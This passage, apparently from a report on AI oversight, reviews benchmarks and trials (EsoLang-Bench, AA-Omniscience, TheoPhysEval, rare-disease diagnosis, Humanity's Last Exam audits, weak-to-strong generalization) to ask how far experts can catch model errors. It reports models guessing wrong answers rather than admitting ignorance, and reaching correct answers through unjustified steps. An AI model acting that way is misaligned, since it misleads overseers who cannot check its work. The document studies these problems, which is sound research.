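It is hard to vary the number of documents about a fact while keeping everything else the same. Programming allows better control, because a researcher can set the same problem in a language with hundreds of thousands of public examples and in one with a few dozen. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) does this with five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as challenges or curiosities and have almost no practical use. Brainfuck programs use only eight symbols, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Befunge-98, the symbols sit on a grid and steer the program up, down, left or right. Whitespace programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables, only functions that apply to other functions. A Shakespeare program is written as the script of a play.

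The benchmark, which first appeared in March 2026, has 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic puzzles about sequences and survivors in a circle. A program counts as correct only if it passes all six of a problem's tests. Sharma and Chopra gave five models the documentation for each language and tried five ways of prompting them. Some of these gave the model feedback on its errors and let it revise its program up to five times.

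The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest score in the esoteric languages, 11.2% in Befunge-98. No model solved any problem in these languages outside the easiest quarter. Showing the models three solved examples raised the average score by less than one percentage point.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote programs that the interpreter (the software that runs them) could read, but many did the wrong thing, often because the model had miscounted its position in memory or sent the program in the wrong direction. In the other three languages, 70–100% of its attempts failed before they started to run. Models asked for Whitespace programs kept adding visible characters, which the interpreter rejected, even when the prompt forbade them.

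Sharma and Chopra attribute the second kind of failure to deeper scarcity, but their figures don't fit this explanation very well. Befunge-98 has fewer public repositories than Whitespace (86 against 125), yet the models did best in Befunge-98, and Whitespace was the only language in which they solved nothing. The breakdown of failures isn't stable either. In the first version of *EsoLang-Bench*, 93% of the Befunge-98 failures came from programs that started running and then crashed or looped forever.

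The low scores may also reflect how hard these languages are to write. Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone can't push scores down to a few percent, because models solve olympiad mathematics and open research problems. But the problems here were easy, and the difficulty was in the notation. A human programmer who had just read the Brainfuck manual would probably struggle too. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that to separate the effect of scarce training data from that of difficulty, someone would have to invent a language and control how much of it a model sees in training.

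A follow-up in June overtook the scores. In March, coding agents that could run their own programs had reached 13.8% at best. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents a workspace where they could edit files, keep what they had written from one problem to the next and run programs as often as they liked. An agent could submit three attempts at each problem, and learned only how many of the six hidden tests each attempt had passed. GPT-5.4 solved 319 of 320 problems. (The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.)

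| Language | Public repositories | Best score from prompting alone | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | not tested |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. When asked to add two numbers in Brainfuck, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted a 1,884-character program it had written directly, which failed. Opus then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-character output passed every test. The generator let it name memory positions and reuse working code, whereas someone writing Brainfuck directly has to keep track of everything at once. When the researchers banned generators, the number of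 Brainfuck problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus.

Weaker agents gained little from the same tools, and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11%. A written description of the generator strategy barely helped the three weaker agents that received it, but a small library of helper code raised the number of Brainfuck problems Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved from 12 to 64. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the same library, so an agent has to be fairly capable already to make up for gaps in its training data.

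Both studies included GPT-5.4, which went from solving almost nothing in the Shakespeare programming language to solving everything, without anyone publishing more Shakespeare programs. The scarcity of documents limited what it could write from the manual and a few corrections much more than what it could work out by trial and error. Trial and error only works for subjects that follow rules and have something to test against, so it can't recover arbitrary facts such as the names of a village's past mayors.

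An interpreter also solves much of the overseer's problem, because someone who can't read Brainfuck can still run the six tests and reject any program that fails, as in Field D of the earlier example. The low scores in the first study didn't mean a large oversight gap, since the tests caught the bad programs. But tests check only the inputs someone thought to include. Sharma and colleagues found that the agents' own local tests often missed unusual cases that the hidden tests caught. If a 24,500-character Brainfuck program did something unwanted on an input outside the tests, very few people could find the problem by reading the code.

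### How often models admit that they do not know

An overseer who lacks the expertise to judge an answer and has no way to test it depends on the model to indicate when it lacks the answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) measure this in *AA-Omniscience* with factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Their main measure, the "hallucination rate", is in effect a guess rate. It is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered partially.

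A knowledgeable model can do badly on this measure. In November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a guess rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered 16% correctly and had a guess rate of 26%. By these figures, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions and Haiku to about 22%. An overseer who could not catch any errors would have accepted more than twice as many wrong answers from GPT-5 as from Haiku.

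The scoring follows the kind of rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend, with a fairly low confidence threshold of 50%. Each wrong answer cancels out a right one, and declining to answer doesn't affect the score.

Newer models know much more, but they differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that runs the test, released a harder version with 3,000 questions in October 2026. The most accurate model on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% of answers correct. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have guess rates of 4% at certain settings. In the firm's November results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it did not get right.

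A model can have a low guess rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the accuracy score.

Fields B and C from the earlier example show how much these differences could matter. The model knows 90% of the answers in Field B and 50% in Field C, and the overseer in each field misses 80% of the errors. With a guess rate of 59% in both fields, the uncaught error rates would be 4.7% in B and 23.6% in C. With a guess rate of 4%, they would be 0.3% and 1.6%. Choosing the more cautious model reduces uncaught errors in both fields by a factor of about 15, but the rate in C is still five times the rate in B. The two rates would be equal only if the model guessed a fifth as often in C as in B, so it would have to be especially cautious about subjects it has read little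 about.

There is little evidence on whether models express doubt when they don't know a rare fact. In the WikiProfile experiments, fewer than 5% of responses were partial, unattempted or impossible to verify, so models that failed to recall a fact nearly always gave a wrong answer. But the researchers told the models to reply with only the answer, which discourages them from expressing doubt. Badhe and colleagues cite research with mixed findings. Training on human feedback can teach models to hedge or decline when a question is obscure, because a wrong answer lowers their reward, but heavy training to follow instructions can make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right about rare facts.

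AA-Omniscience, as it stands, can't show whether a model becomes more cautious as documents about a fact become scarcer. Its questions come from economically important areas such as law, health, business and software, and Artificial Analysis breaks down the net scores by domain and programming language. But a law question can concern a famous constitutional case or a county ordinance. Measuring the change in caution would require a guess rate for each kind of question, along with document counts like those of Kandpal and colleagues.

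## Tests that set specialists against models

Document counts and guess rates describe only the model, but its information advantage also depends on how its overseer would do on the same questions. Researchers therefore have to test people too, and the result depends on whom they choose. The strictest baseline is the best specialist in the exact subfield, and a specialist in a neighboring topic is a lower one. A model can know less than the best specialist and still know far more than the person checking its work, so the baseline that usually matters for oversight is the available reviewer, who may be a generalist with a search engine and a few minutes.

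### Fifty unpublished physics problems

Theoretical physics resembles the imaginary Field B, with many documents and few experts. Physicists put most of their papers online, but only a handful of people may be able to check a calculation on any one topic. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from 32 specialists.

Contributors were asked for ordinary research calculations that extend a known result, and advised to publish anything more important instead. Each problem had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to verify, hard to guess and absent from the literature. Some problems came from specialists' unpublished research notes. More often, specialists took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed its parameters. This is little work for someone who still has the original code, but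 anyone else must first find the paper, understand it and rebuild the calculation.

One problem is to find the Page time of a black string, which is a black hole stretched along an extra dimension. The Page time is the moment when the entropy of the escaping radiation stops growing. An earlier paper had worked out a similar case in five dimensions. Solving the new problem requires rewriting the equations for four dimensions and solving them numerically, taking care near the points where they break down. One of the earlier paper's authors needed about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern AI agents, only a few other experts could have solved it, and that they would have needed several days.

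The answers to such problems are often formulas, which can take many equivalent forms. The researchers asked for numbers instead, because a language model judging whether two formulas match would have made mistakes of its own. For example, one contributor wanted the rate at which axions (hypothetical particles) turn into photons inside a solid. The researchers supplied a refractive index, a particle speed and several other values, and asked for the rate at two different particle masses. Prompts could include quantities that the calculation did not need, so an agent also had to know which ones to use. This format made the answers very hard to guess, but it introduced some ambiguity. Two prompts turned out not to specify a convention fully, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer to each.

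Every agent attempted the whole set twice. On the realistic track, it could search the web and write and run programs. On the isolated track, it could run programs but had no web access.

| Agent | Solved with web access (of 50) | Solved without web access (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
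| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web access, Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem.

The small difference between the tracks is surprising, because many problems depend on formulas from particular papers. For one problem, a person would have to look up the paper just to learn what the symbols mean. An agent that relied on looking up such information should have done much worse without the web. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature.

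The scores alone don't show whether the agents remembered formulas or derived them again, and they may have done some of both. An agent can repair a half-remembered formula more easily than a half-remembered birthday because it can check the formula against the rest of the theory. Some prompts also supplied key references, including those for a set of linked problems. GLM did better without the web largely because, with web access, it made a sign error early in that set and carried it through the rest.

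The problems cover eleven themes, including fluid flow, microbial ecology and quantum gravity. A specialist in one theme would often not know the terminology of another, and Chandra and colleagues don't believe that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. The "best specialist" for this test is therefore a group, and a company that wanted people of that standard to check all of Astra's answers would need to hire most of the 32 contributors.

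### Subtler mistakes from stronger models

Some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to an expert. In the black string problem, Gemini and GLM used formulas from the earlier paper that hold only in five dimensions. Opus's errors on the realistic track were subtler. In one problem, it found a relevant paper and used that paper's starting conditions instead of the different ones in the prompt. It avoided this mistake when it had no web access.

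In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern when they gave 39 models 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics. GPT-6.1 Sol solved all of them and Opus 5.5 missed one. Weak models mostly applied the wrong physics. When strong models failed, they usually had the physics right but made a calculation error, answered a slightly different question or gave a familiar textbook result when the problem required a different one.

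These examples suggest that a more accurate model might make mistakes that are harder to notice, a possibility the theory left open. That would lower *d*, the share of a model's errors that the overseer catches. A textbook result used where it doesn't apply would probably convince a specialist in a neighboring field, who knows the textbook but not the exception. However, neither team measured how many errors a reviewer would catch, and the best models made too few errors for a firm conclusion.

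Liu and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning and found that even strong models sometimes reached correct answers through steps that did not justify them, though more capable models did so less often. A test that scores only final answers counts these cases as successes, but physicists who wanted to reuse the derivation would still have to find the flaw themselves.

### Errors in the specialists' solutions

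Chandra and colleagues at first thought that Astra had failed several more problems on the realistic track. They rechecked these problems with the specialists who had written them and found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected the errors, Astra's answers to these problems were all right. The only remaining failure was a problem that no agent solved. It asked for an equation whose solution would match a curve in a picture, and its intended answer depended partly on a loose reading of the prompt.

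In these cases, the best available overseers initially rejected correct answers. As with an uncaught error, the specialists' first judgment failed to separate right from wrong. They had the advantage of having devised the problem, and could retrace the calculation when challenged. A reviewer who couldn't do that would have had little reason to doubt the answer key, and would have marked Astra's answer wrong.

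People found these errors by rechecking answers where the model disagreed with the key. They usually don't recheck answers where the two agree, so some errors could have been missed. If a specialist and a model both relied on the same faulty formula from a published paper, they would get the same wrong number and nobody would investigate. Answers like these are very unlikely to match by luck, so any remaining errors would probably have a shared source.

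Problems with answer keys are common in this field. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited apparent errors in six physics benchmarks, including part of Humanity's Last Exam, and traced most of them to the benchmark or its grading.

Astra's score of 49 out of 50 has other limits. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once on each track, so a difference of three problems could be chance. They had no human control group. By their own estimate, a typical problem takes a world expert about a day or less and would take specialists in adjacent areas considerably longer. Some contributors used AI tools to work on their solutions, so information about the problems may have leaked to the companies that train the models.

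The test also covers only calculations with a definite answer. Physicists have to decide what is worth calculating, too. Chandra and colleagues say current agents are poor at this and, when asked for new problems, tend to dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting. The researchers base this on their experience using the agents, not on a measurement.

### Questions without a single right answer

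Specialists can also test a model on open questions, but then they have to grade the answers themselves. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) did this for cuprates, copper-based materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists have studied cuprates since 1986 and still disagree about how they work. Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions about the field, then graded answers from six AI systems without knowing which system wrote each one.

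One question asked for the evidence behind a particular theory of cuprates. The specialists listed ten things that a full answer should mention, and even the best answers covered only a few. An outsider would find this kind of error hard to catch, because every sentence in an incomplete answer can be true, and noticing that something important is missing requires knowing the literature.

The systems in this study date from around 2024 and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so their performance is weak evidence about current models. The two that worked from a collection of 1,726 papers chosen with the specialists' help beat the four that relied on their training and the web. The difficulty of the grading is still relevant, since Guo and colleagues say that only world experts with deep experience could do it accurately. They didn't have specialists answer the questions under the same conditions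 as the models, so the study doesn't measure an information advantage.

A cheaper approach is to have specialists write a detailed checklist for each task and let a model apply it. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, collects 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance, education and the humanities. In one, a credit analyst has to compare the finances of two defense companies. Most tasks have 15 to 40 checkpoints, which specialists weighted by importance. The researchers scored models on 245 of the tasks.

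| Model | Overall | Finance | Law | Humanities and social sciences | Engineering and applied sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 73.3% | 65.5% | 83.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 84.7% | 64.8% | 80.6% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.2% | 30.3% | 47.3% | 52.3% | 25.5% |

These scores are from April 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released much stronger models since. *Xpertbench* gives no score for people, so a score of 66% doesn't mean that a model is two-thirds as good as a professional. A good lawyer might also miss some of the points on another lawyer's checklist. The researchers also deliberately picked tasks that were hard for the models of the time, which lowers the scores.

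The judge in this test was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest-scoring model in the published results. For each task it received the checklist and an example answer that specialists had graded. It agreed with specialists more often than it disagreed, by 52 percentage points, which means 76% agreement if every comparison counted as one or the other. With a specialist's checklist to make answers easier to check, a weak overseer can therefore do a fair amount of the grading.

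However, a checklist still requires a specialist for every task. The researchers also chose tasks that are common in each profession and excluded overly specialized ones, so the results for law and the humanities don't show how models would do on, say, the customary law of one region.

### Rare diseases

A doctor treating a patient with a rare disease may never have seen another case, and the nearest specialist may be in a different country. Published cases are also scarce. Rare diseases are closer to the imaginary Field C in having few documents and few experts, although together they affect about 400 million people. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an average wait of 6.2 years for a confirmed diagnosis.

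Early results with language models were mixed. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which GPT-4 beat conventional diagnostic software and others in which GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 lost to it. That software matches a standardized list of the patient's symptoms against a database.

Part of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the information the models were given. Yang and colleagues built a specialized model, RareSeek-R1, and tested it on 4,306 hospital records. Its first suggested diagnosis was correct for 68% of them. When they gave it only the symptoms that software had extracted from the records, the figure fell to 19%. The full notes also contain test results, family history and how the patient responded to treatment. They report that RareSeek-R1 performed about as well as experienced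 physicians, and that physicians did better with its help.

Chen and colleagues ran a randomized trial of RaDaR, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. They had trained it on 49,170 published case reports and 104,666 synthetic cases, which a language model wrote from databases of rare diseases and their symptoms. The real reports covered 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and the synthetic cases raised coverage to about 33%. In an experiment with a smaller model, adding synthetic cases improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points on diseases with no real cases in the training set. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases remained outside the training data because the databases did not list their symptoms.

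The trial enrolled 84 physicians from 28 Chinese hospitals, who worked in neurology, internal medicine or pediatrics. Of the 76 who finished, half had four years of experience or less. Each physician received five cases from their own specialty, and the researchers had cut off every record before the diagnosis or a decisive test appeared. The physicians first diagnosed each case from their own knowledge, then tried it again with help. One group could search the internet but not use any language model, while the other could use both the internet and RaDaR.

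| | Internet only (40 physicians) | Internet and RaDaR (36 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses before any help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct diagnoses with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Wrong diagnoses given with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

RaDaR raised the physicians' accuracy by 21 percentage points over internet search alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 32 points. Both groups took just under four minutes per case.

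Wrong diagnoses were less common with RaDaR (51%, compared with 72% without it), but confident wrong diagnoses were more common. The confidence figures work out to 39 confident errors in 200 diagnoses (about 20%) for physicians without RaDaR and 60 in 180 (33%) for physicians with it. A doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis may skip the extra test or second opinion that an unsure doctor would probably seek.

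Physicians in this trial made more confident errors when they had help from RaDaR. These errors are the trial's closest measure of how often physicians failed to catch the model's mistakes, but Chen and colleagues do not report separate results for the cases in which RaDaR was wrong. Some physicians may have accepted a wrong suggestion from RaDaR, and others may have rejected a right one.

There is some reason to think the model supplied many of them. On 211 records from the hospital that provided the trial cases, RaDaR's list of five possible diseases included the right one only 67% of the time. That error rate is far higher than Astra's in physics, as the contrast between Fields B and C would lead us to expect. But RaDaR is also a much smaller model than Astra and worked from incomplete records, so the scarcity of documents is only one possible explanation.

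### How the baseline changes the result

The physicians in the trial were the kind of reviewers a hospital might have available. They correctly diagnosed about 12% of the cases alone and 28% with the internet. The specialists who had treated the patients eventually got every case right, because the researchers used their confirmed diagnoses as the answer key. RaDaR would look far more knowledgeable than the trial physicians but less accurate than those specialists, who also had results from further tests.

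Chen and colleagues also compared RaDaR with doctors at two leading hospitals, using the records of 113 patients. They gave the model each patient's notes visit by visit. In 61% of cases, it listed the final diagnosis before the doctors had recorded any suspicion of it, and in 13% it never listed the diagnosis. On average, it was ahead by almost two months. The comparison favored RaDaR, because it could list up to ten diseases at each visit, whereas a doctor had to write down the disease or order a specific test for it. Since every patient had a rare disease, the results do not show how often the model would suggest one for a patient without one.

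On the physics problems, the measured advantage can vary widely while the model's answers stay the same. Chandra and colleagues tested no people, so the scores for the last two baselines in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Correct answers out of 50 | Astra's information advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Best specialist for each problem, after corrections | 50 | −2 points |
| Specialist next door | 10 (assumed) | 78 points |
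| Reviewer actually available | 0 (assumed) | 98 points |

The specialists have a perfect score by definition, since the answer key is their own work. Several of their uncorrected solutions were wrong, so they would have scored lower than Astra on their first try. Even with the strictest baseline, then, who scores higher depends on whether the specialists get a second try.

Astra gave only one wrong answer, so its uncaught error rate can't exceed 2% with any of these overseers. This is evidence against the expert-scarcity hypothesis, at least for a very strong model and calculations with definite answers. GLM got 29 of the 50 problems wrong on the realistic track, so its uncaught error rate would be 58% if a reviewer approved every answer.

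### Fields without an answer key

All of these tests depend on someone being able to say what a good answer is. Chandra and colleagues found it easier to get problems in quantum field theory, which is full of hard calculations with verifiable answers, than in some other areas of physics. *Xpertbench* discarded tasks that had no clear criteria for success. These choices are sensible for a test, but they leave out the subjects where an overseer would have the most trouble.

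The rare-disease studies have the same limitation. They include only patients who eventually received a confirmed diagnosis, because the researchers needed one to score the answers. This excludes patients whose disease no doctor has identified, and if a model suggested a diagnosis for one of them, there might be nobody who could tell whether it was right.

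## Audits of answers written by specialists

Specialists sometimes write wrong answer keys, as some physicists found when GPT-6 Astra's answers differed from theirs. Several groups have tried to measure how often this happens in Humanity's Last Exam, a test with 2,500 public questions from more than a hundred subjects.

Nearly 1,000 people wrote the exam's questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. One question is about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires translating a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Syrian script. Few people could check either answer, so the exam is a reasonable test of how reliable specialists are at the edge of their fields.

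### How questions got into the exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the exam's organizers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected the questions. Contributors first tried each question on leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1. They could submit a question with a short written answer only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions had passed. Reviewers and organizers cut these to 6,000 candidates and then to the public 2,500, and held others back as a private set. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, so contributors had a good reason to look for questions that models would fail.

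The reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had graduate degrees in their fields, but they mostly judged whether a question was precise, difficult and within the guidelines. Because many of the questions were so specialized, reviewers did not have to verify an author's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. For some questions, the author may have been the only person to check the answer before release. The organizers later offered rewards to people who reported errors.

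### Four estimates of the error rate

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI research agents, audited all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used independent specialists and Crow, an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. FutureHouse concluded that published papers directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers. A contradicted answer may still be right, since published papers can be mistaken. According to Ríos, the literature supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation. FutureHouse released 149 validated questions as a cleaner test.

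The organizers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They used several reviewers for each question, let question writers defend their answers, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. They calculate that the rate would have been 25% if a single dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. Most of the difference between their estimate and FutureHouse's could therefore come from the rule for counting errors.

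The organizers' estimate for the whole exam is 15.4%. Before release, they had students from leading American universities solve a sample of 200 questions in full. The organizers, question writers and students discussed each apparent error until they agreed. The organizers then removed or revised questions with similar problems and repeated the exercise on a new sample. The process may have missed some errors, because the students probably knew less about each subject than the question writers did, and the writers had an interest in defending their questions.

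*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) closely reviewed 99 text-only physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

| Questions | Who checked them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from all subjects | Students, with authors and organizers | 15.4% disagreement |
| 321 in chemistry and biology | AI literature agent and outside specialists | 29% contradicted by papers |
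| Subset in biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers, with replies from authors | About 18% disagreement |
| 99 in physics | Yeadon and colleagues | 16% wrong or unphysical |

### Alibaba's check of the whole exam

In *HLE-Verified* (February 2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, including its Qwen team, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, and several leading models tried each question eight times. Alibaba's specialists then made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions (27%) without changes. Where a question seemed repairable, two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections, and Alibaba's reviewers chose between or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) stayed uncertain.

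This does not mean that 73% of the answers were wrong. Some revisions corrected only the explanation or the notation, which doesn't affect a model's score. A question could also be uncertain because nobody on the project had the right expertise.

The models' scores allow a rough estimate of how many text-only questions had their wording or answer changed. On those questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 percentage points, while on the whole text-only exam it rose by 10 points. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 26% of the exam (10 divided by 38). Most of the other models' scores imply nearly the same share. Revised questions that originally had wrong answers make up a smaller share, since some of the changes were only to the wording, but there may be more wrong answers among the uncertain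 questions.

Some of the gain may come from the review method. The reviewers could see where models' answers differed from the key, and they considered model-generated corrections. This may have moved the revised answers toward the answers models tend to produce.

### How the filter multiplies errors

All of these percentages are for questions that were kept because models failed them, and this filter favors questions with wrong answer keys. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question stays in the exam.

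Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions and get 5% of the answers wrong. The models "fail" all 50 of those questions because their answers don't match the key. They also fail 10% of the 950 questions with correct keys, which is 95 more. The exam keeps 145 questions, and the share of them with wrong keys is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 34%

The exam's error rate is therefore nearly seven times that of the specialists who wrote it. The problem gets worse as models improve. If the models failed only 2% of the questions with correct keys, 19 of those questions would remain, and 72% of the exam's questions would have wrong keys. These figures assume that models never make the same mistake as the specialist. When they do, the filter removes the question because their answer matches the key.

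On the real exam, if 15.4% of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter had wrong answer keys, that would be about 2,000 questions, or 3% of the 70,000 attempts. The contributors' true error rate was probably higher, because many attempts may have been new versions of a question that a model had already solved, and reviewers presumably removed some errors between the 13,000 submissions and the final exam. Even so, a benchmark can have an error rate of 15% or 29% when the specialists who wrote it are wrong much less often.

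The filter may also have encouraged people to write worse questions. FutureHouse blames it for some trick questions, including one about which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objects that scientists have made only five atoms of it and expect it to be a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it as terrestrial matter. A chemist could know all of this and still write the question because models get it wrong.

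A stricter review can catch more of these problems. *FrontierScience* (2026), a test of scientific tasks, had an independent specialist check every question and solution, and discarded any question on which the specialist and the writer couldn't agree. But it also discarded some tasks that OpenAI's models solved, so any wrong answers that both specialists missed were still more likely than correct ones to stay in.

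A question can be flawed even when models' answers match the answer key. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, reexamined 40 of its 380 multiple-choice questions after testing 21 models. These were the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had answered correctly. Reviewers marked 2 for removal and 19 for revision. Since only 20 of the questions came from the difficult group, at least one of the 21 flawed questions was one that every model had answered correctly. The flaw may have been minor, but an audit of only the models' failures would have missed it.

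### When specialists disagree

The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam call their figures rates of expert disagreement, and disagreement doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. One question relies on Basquin's law, which engineers use to estimate how long a part will last under repeated stress. The official answer assumes a limit of ten million cycles, but the question doesn't say which limit to use, and Yeadon and colleagues point out that one million is equally standard.

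In other cases, a document can settle the matter. According to the exam's answer to one question, opened single-dose drug ampules remain usable for one hour in a sterile environment. The author cited the official US pharmacy standard. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the same standard as allowing an hour only for vials and concluded that ampules must be used immediately. The pharmacists who maintain the standard could presumably say who is right.

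A disagreement about what adult snakeflies eat is harder to resolve. The official answer was nectar, and its author said that several papers had recorded this. FutureHouse searched the literature and couldn't find good evidence for it, which is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove the author wrong. The organizers say that in several cases one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed an answer. They also deliberately included questions based on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders may be unable to check. The contributor may then be the best overseer available, but nobody else can tell how good their oversight is.

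Auditors can still learn about specialists' reliability from their disagreements when no higher authority exists. If a question has one right answer and two specialists give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Their average error rate must therefore be at least half the rate at which they disagree. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on their error rate, because specialists who agree may have learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

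In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six specialists independently assessed 18 physics solutions written by AI models. Pairs of them agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but they named the same step as the first error only 43% of the time. When two specialists disagree on whether a solution contains an error, one of them must be wrong, so the 14% disagreement means these judgments were wrong at least 7% of the time on average. The sample was small, and some of the disagreement was about whether to count false starts as errors, a rule the researchers clarified afterwards.

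Disagreement rates also depend on how many specialists there are. The rate rises with the number of reviewers who can each flag a question and falls if they must reach a consensus, as in the organizers' figures of 25% and 18%. In a field with only one expert, nobody can disagree and the measured rate is zero, so a field could look more reliable just because it is more obscure.

### Common and obscure subjects

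None of these audits compares error rates between common and obscure subjects. Zhai and colleagues report results by discipline, but only for the questions that failed their first check. They judged 37% of these answers wrong in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine. In physics, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, they left about two-thirds to three-quarters uncertain. They limited their repairs to five areas where they thought they could reliably establish the right answer, and the humanities were not among them. A discipline may therefore have few confirmed errors only because few people could confirm them.

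The differences between disciplines are also weak evidence about obscurity. The hummingbird question and a question about how the human heart works are both about biology, but far more people could answer the second. To compare questions by obscurity, researchers would have to count the relevant documents and available specialists for each one, as Kandpal and colleagues did for documents. They would also have to check questions from before the filter was applied, because otherwise a higher error rate in obscure subjects could just reflect how often models failed there.

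FutureHouse's method is also limited in obscure subjects because the literature can contradict an answer only if someone has written about the subject. A wrong answer about an undocumented local custom would escape this audit. Researchers would need another way to find the truth, which is easier in some subjects than in others. An anatomist could settle the hummingbird question by dissecting a hummingbird, but the only check on a translation from Palmyrene may be another person who reads Palmyrene.

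## Training strong models on weak supervisors' labels

Developers use people's answers to train models as well as to test them. If the people make mistakes, perhaps because no specialist was available, the model may learn those mistakes. But it may also become more accurate than its teachers, because it knows a lot about the subject from pretraining and may only need to learn what kind of answer people want. Researchers call this improvement over the teachers weak-to-strong generalization. If it worked reliably, a shortage of experts would matter much less, since developers could train a knowledgeable model on amateurs' labels and still get mostly correct answers.

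### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI, with small language models standing in for human overseers. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on questions with correct answers. The supervisor then labeled a new set of questions, getting some wrong, and they trained a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels. They also trained the same large model on correct answers to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision, a result called the strong ceiling.

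The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

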